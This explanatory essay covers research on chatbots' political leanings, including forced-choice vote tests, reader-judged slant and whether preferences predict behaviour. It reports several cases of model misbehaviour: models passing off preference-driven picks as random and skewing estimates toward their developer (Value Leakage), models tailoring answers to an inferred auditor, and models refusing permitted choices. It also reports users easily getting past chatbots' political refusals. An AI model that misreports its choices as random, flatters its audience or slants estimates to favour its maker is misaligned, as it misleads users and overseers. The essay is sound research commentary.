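Grok's developer interface also added about 1,240 tokens (words or pieces of words) to every request, and Convovo could neither see nor remove them. Parikh suspects they are hidden instructions, but they could also be something else, such as a description of the search tool. Because outsiders can't read these tokens, nobody can attribute Grok's votes to the model alone.

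### The developer interface and the app

OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and a prompt that required a recommendation, which "doesn't reflect the experience people have" in ChatGPT. Convovo's results support the objection, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question.

The objection concerns how often users get a recommendation, rather than which party it favours. The two can be separated:

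P(recommends the Democrat) = P(answers) × P(Democrat, if it answers)

Tests through the developer interface estimate the last term. Suppose the app answers 2% of such requests and names the Democrat in 97% of those answers. Then only about 1.9% of users who ask would get a Democratic recommendation, even though the model's preference is as strong as in Convovo's test.

The app's refusals can also be bypassed. Parikh later got recommendations from both apps with simple prompts, and they largely matched the earlier ones. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026) describes a separate test by the broadcaster NPR, in which four of five chatbots produced lists of candidates when pushed. Brookings likewise found most chatbots' political safeguards easy to get around, though Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to take its two quizzes.

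Direct requests for a vote may be rare. In a Pew Research Center survey that TechCrunch cited, only 8% of Americans said they use chatbots for election information, and most of those users wanted to know where the candidates stand. Parikh argues that a chatbot's preference could still affect such conversations, for example when a user asks which issues matter most. Convovo's test doesn't cover these conversations.

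### Why 479 races don't make a scale

Convovo's results show which party each model favours but not how far left or right it stands. Each candidate appears in only one race, so the data consist of 479 separate pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model can place options on one scale only if comparisons connect them. Repeating the questions doesn't help, because even a model with a mild leaning can pick the same side almost every time when the two candidates are far apart.

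The candidates' positions would supply the missing link. Suppose the Democrat stands at *d* on a left-right scale, the Republican at *r*, and the midpoint between them is *m*. In the spatial model described earlier, a chooser with ideal point *x* and decisiveness *b* picks the Democrat with log-odds

2*b*(*r* − *d*)(*m* − *x*)

The chooser favours the Democrat whenever *x* lies to the left of the midpoint. Races with different midpoints therefore provide different information:

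| Democrat | Republican | Midpoint | Chooser at −0.5 | Chooser at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | −2 | Republican | Democrat |
| −3 | 3 | 0 | Democrat | Democrat |
| −1 | 5 | 2 | Democrat | Democrat |

The two choosers would differ only in the first race, between a left-wing Democrat and a moderate Republican. If GPT picked the Democrat even in races like that one, it would look like a left-wing chooser rather than a moderate one.

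It might also just be voting for the party. To allow for this, a researcher can add a constant *p* for the pull of the Democratic label, which gives

2*b* · (*r* − *d*)*m* − 2*bx* · (*r* − *d*) + *p*

A logistic regression of the choices on (*r* − *d*)*m* and (*r* − *d*) then estimates all three unknowns. Dividing the second coefficient by the first and reversing the sign gives *x*. This works only if the distance between the candidates varies from race to race. If the candidates were six points apart in every race, (*r* − *d*) would be a constant like *p*, and the regression couldn't separate a left-wing position from party loyalty.

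Sitting members of Congress have voting records, but many challengers don't, so a researcher would have to estimate those challengers' positions from other data, such as their donors. GPT's choices also vary little, with 29 Republican picks, so the estimate of its position would be imprecise even with perfect data on the candidates.

### When the user states a preference

People who want help with a ballot often tell the chatbot what they care about. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a California Democrat who faced 61 candidates for governor, uploaded the ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values. Here the best answer depends on the user, so a chatbot may be right to recommend a Democrat to one person and a Republican to another.

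Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* (2026) covers questions of this kind. The project asks the models behind the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the same questions every day, with the candidates in random order. In one example, an undecided Alaska voter who wants to limit new oil and gas drilling asks which candidate for governor comes closest to that priority. All four models named the Democrat, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins.

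They often disagreed on other questions, with at least one of the four naming a different candidate 42% of the time over 30 days. Compared with the polls, the models' picks leaned towards the Republicans in the Senate races in Alaska, Iowa and Maine, and towards the Democrats in Ohio's Senate race and Alaska's race for governor. This contrasts sharply with Convovo's result, although the models and questions also differed.

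Comparing chatbots' picks with polls is a poor way to measure bias, however. In Maine, the Democrat led the polls by 0.7 points, while the Republican, Susan Collins, led the chatbots' picks by 12 points. Suppose a monitor asks about ten priorities, and Collins is the better match for six. A perfectly accurate chatbot would pick her 60% of the time, even if most voters cared only about the other four. A better benchmark would be an expert's judgment of which candidate fits each priority.

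Some of the disagreement may still be political. Alaska News' *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026) followed the same four chatbots in six Senate races for two months. The chatbots agreed on healthcare but differed on prices, and Grok leaned Republican. Grok's leaning therefore also appears in answers to questions that give some information about the voter.

#### Voter profiles

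Miyazaki and Hall systematically varied the voter in a study of the part of a Japanese election in which people vote for a party rather than a person. They gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI invented voter profiles that combined different genders, regions and types of area with 25 versions of the voter's policy views, producing 36,300 observations. The ballot had eleven parties, from the Communists to the far-right Sanseito, so the answers give more information about political position than a choice between two parties would.

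This design can separate appropriate advice from a model's own leaning. Users would want the recommendation to change with the voter's policy views, but a change when only the voter's gender differs is harder to justify. If the model matches left-wing voters accurately but matches right-wing voters with parties to the left of them, the errors suggest a leaning in the model or gaps in its information about right-wing parties.

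Refusals also complicate these comparisons. In *LLMs as voting advice machines* (2026), which gave models descriptions of American voters, the refusal rate ranged from 6.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 91.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. Newer versions tended to refuse more often than older ones.

Before the 2024 election, MIT researchers added statements about the user, such as "I am a Republican" or "I am a woman", to the questions they asked chatbots about the campaign, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. Fortune (2025) reports that these details swayed the answers, though how much varied between models.

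A prompt that leaves out the user may not be neutral either. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking, and that standard political questionnaires partly measure this adaptation. A long series of policy questions looks like research, so a model may give the answers a researcher would be likely to prefer.

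Researchers can check whether a model's position depends on the user by running the same forced pairs three times, once with no information about the user, once with a Democratic user and once with a Republican user. Suppose the model scores −5, −6 and −1. The score of −5 would then predict the model's position reasonably well for Democrats but badly for Republicans. Publishing only that score would hide the difference, even if the score were reliable.

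### Ordinary answers and readers' judgments

Grok cast Republican votes, but when the Washington Post tested how chatbots answer ordinary political questions in June 2026, Grok presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, according to Digital Trends. It still gave more right-leaning responses than the other chatbots. Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab markets to Christians and conservatives, also frequently gave left-leaning answers.

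The two tests ordered the models similarly, with Grok to the right of its competitors, but Grok's own position differed between them. The tasks were different, and the version of Grok may also have changed between June and October. Either could explain the gap.

#### Comparing texts for slant

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the largest study of how readers see chatbots' political answers. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) reproduces the abstract, which describes 180,126 assessments by 10,007 Americans, or 18 per person, of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The questions were meant to resemble those people actually ask, and Stanford Graduate School of Business explains that some came from the respondents themselves.

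Respondents saw answers from different models side by side without knowing which model wrote each one. They perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed. For 18 of the 30 questions, they saw a left-wing slant in almost every model's answer. One widely used model leaned left on 24 topics.

Comparing two texts shows only which is further left. To say that nearly all models lean left, the researchers also needed readers to judge whether a text was slanted and, if so, in which direction. The scale's zero point is therefore the readers' idea of a neutral answer.

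A model that takes a side when forced can still write balanced answers, and the reverse is also possible. A model with no preference may also write an accurate account of climate science that some readers see as left-wing. Agreement between Democrats and Republicans makes the perceived slant harder to dismiss as partisan suspicion, but it doesn't show that the text is wrong.

A simple instruction to take a neutral stance led the models to express more ambivalence. Readers found the answers more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. A company can therefore reduce perceived slant without retraining the model. Adding the instruction to the forced-choice prompts would be an easy way to test whether it also changes the model's choices.

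The ranking of models by slant has varied. In May 2025, Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reported that readers saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's Gemini as the most neutral. *AI's Political Architecture*, which covers models released by late summer 2025, reports that readers judged Grok the most left-wing. A year later, Grok was to the right of its competitors in the Post's test. Any study that compares forced choices with readers' judgments needs to use the same model versions for both.

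#### What developers aim for

The companies' stated goals concern how a chatbot treats its users, not where its choices place it on a political scale. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that ChatGPT should be "objective by default". In response to the Post's test, Google said that it builds Gemini to avoid favouring any ideology, and Anthropic said that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally.

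To test whether a chatbot treats both sides equally, a researcher has to send it matching requests from each side, such as an essay for stricter gun laws and an essay against them, and compare the length, quality and caveats of the answers. A chatbot could pass this test and still choose the left-wing policy in every forced pair. It could also fail by writing good essays for one side and refusing the other, even if its forced choices averaged out at the centre. A company that reports equal treatment and a researcher who reports a left-wing position may therefore both be right about the same chatbot.

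### Do preferences affect behaviour?

A forced-choice score can predict ordinary answers only if the preferences behind it also show up in other tasks. There is good evidence that they show up in the advice chatbots give, but only weak evidence that they affect the quality of chatbots' work.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five leading models at the UK AI Security Institute. They asked each model which of two donation recipients it preferred, for all 2,556 pairs of 72 recipients, and turned the answers into Elo ratings, which work much like Bradley-Terry scores. In separate conversations, the models advised a user on which of two recipients to give to. The rankings from the models' stated preferences and from their advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

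Such high figures are unsurprising because the two tasks were almost the same. In a stricter test, the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, and the amounts still correlated with their preferences at 0.80 to 0.91. Both results depended on getting the models to answer, so the researchers made them begin with a statement of compliance. The pairwise prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

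Without the compliance statement, the models often refused. They refused more when they ranked the recipients low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83), especially when they ranked both low. If the same happens with policies, the pairs that a model answers will contain too many of the policies it ranks high.

Preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues also gave them reading questions in which a correct answer earned prize money for a given recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they ranked the recipient high, a third showed signs of the opposite, and the other two showed no clear effect. The researchers found no effect in any model on complex multi-step tasks.

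#### The utility-behaviour gap

Zhou and Ackerman call this difference between choices and work a "utility-behavior gap". In their writing competition, described earlier, a promise to fund an outcome that the model ranked high did not reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while an instruction to try hard did in 25 of them. The outcomes, some of them policies, came from the top and bottom thirds of each model's ranking.

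The 95% interval for the average win rate of work for preferred outcomes is 48.7% to 53.6%, so the data are consistent with at most a small average effect. Larger gaps between the two outcomes didn't raise the win rate. The models produced no better work when it could save 1,000 people than in a competition with no stated outcome, and letting them reason before writing an essay made no difference.

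Yet the models did write worse when a win would fund a harmful cause. That work won only 40.5% of its comparisons with work written for no cause. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. In politics, a model could rank a policy low without writing any worse for its supporters, but its help might be worse if its training had taught it to treat the policy as harmful.

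All of this concerns effort, but most users care more about content. A model that chooses a carbon tax over a border wall might explain both with equal effort and still describe the tax more favourably. Zhou and Ackerman did not test this.

#### Preferences that affect answers

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models' preferences can affect the content of their answers. In one experiment, models stated how much they liked various leisure activities. In a separate conversation, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models picked their preferred activities more often, even when they could have used a clock to choose randomly. They mostly presented the picks as random.

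Factual estimates also shifted. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI. GPT models did not similarly favour OpenAI. In an exploratory test, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This conflicts with Zhou and Ackerman's result, though the tasks were very different.

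Betley and colleagues note that the biases were often small, and none of their tests was about party politics, though the design would work for that too. A researcher could ask a model to estimate the cost of a housing plan, varying only whether a Democrat or a Republican had proposed it, and see whether the estimate changes. If models with strongly left-wing forced choices gave lower estimates for the Democrat's plan, the forced-choice score would have predicted a bias that affects users.

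There is also evidence that forced choices can exaggerate a model's concerns. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from one-off decisions with those estimated from strategic games. Every model gave great weight to the environment in the one-off decisions, but the estimated weight was substantially lower in the games. The models' concern for the other player's payoff also fell. This resembles the Swiss result, in which models looked more progressive on a questionnaire than in referendums.

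### Testing predictions against real use

The most direct way to test a forced-choice score is to use it to predict a chatbot's ordinary answers before collecting them. A researcher would estimate a position on each issue from forced pairs, predict which way the app's answers on that issue will lean, and have readers from both parties judge the answers without knowing the prediction.

The predictions have to be more accurate than guessing "left" every time. In the study by Westwood and colleagues, readers saw a left-wing slant in nearly all models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions, so that guess would have been right in about 60% of cases or more. A useful score has to identify the issues on which a model departs from the general pattern, or the models that differ from the rest.

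The existing results loosely agree. Phan and colleagues' forced choices between policies put GPT-5.5 well to the left of Grok 4.3, and later versions of the two models voted for opposite parties in Convovo's test. But with only two models, a measure that ordered them at random would be right half the time.

Records of real conversations are an imperfect benchmark because they mix the chatbot's behaviour with its users' politics. Suppose two chatbots behave identically, giving left-leaning answers to 70% of Democrats' questions and 40% of Republicans'. If the first chatbot's users are 80% Democrats and 20% Republicans, and the second's are split evenly, the first will give left-leaning answers 64% of the time and the second 55%, solely because their users differ.

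Scripted questions avoid this, since every chatbot gets the same ones, but they may not resemble what people ask. A reasonable compromise is to collect real questions from users who support different parties and ask every chatbot all of them. Researchers could then weight the answers by how common each question is among a given chatbot's users, which would distinguish the effect of the chatbot's behaviour from that of its audience.

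A successful prediction would show that the score is useful for the product, questions and period tested. It wouldn't locate the political centre, because using readers' judgments of neutrality as the benchmark is itself a choice. A failed prediction wouldn't prove that the forced choices were measured badly, since a system prompt or a refusal can keep a real preference from showing in the app. That preference could reappear in a product that another company builds on the developer interface, so that company has reason to care about the forced-choice score even if ChatGPT's users never encounter the preference.
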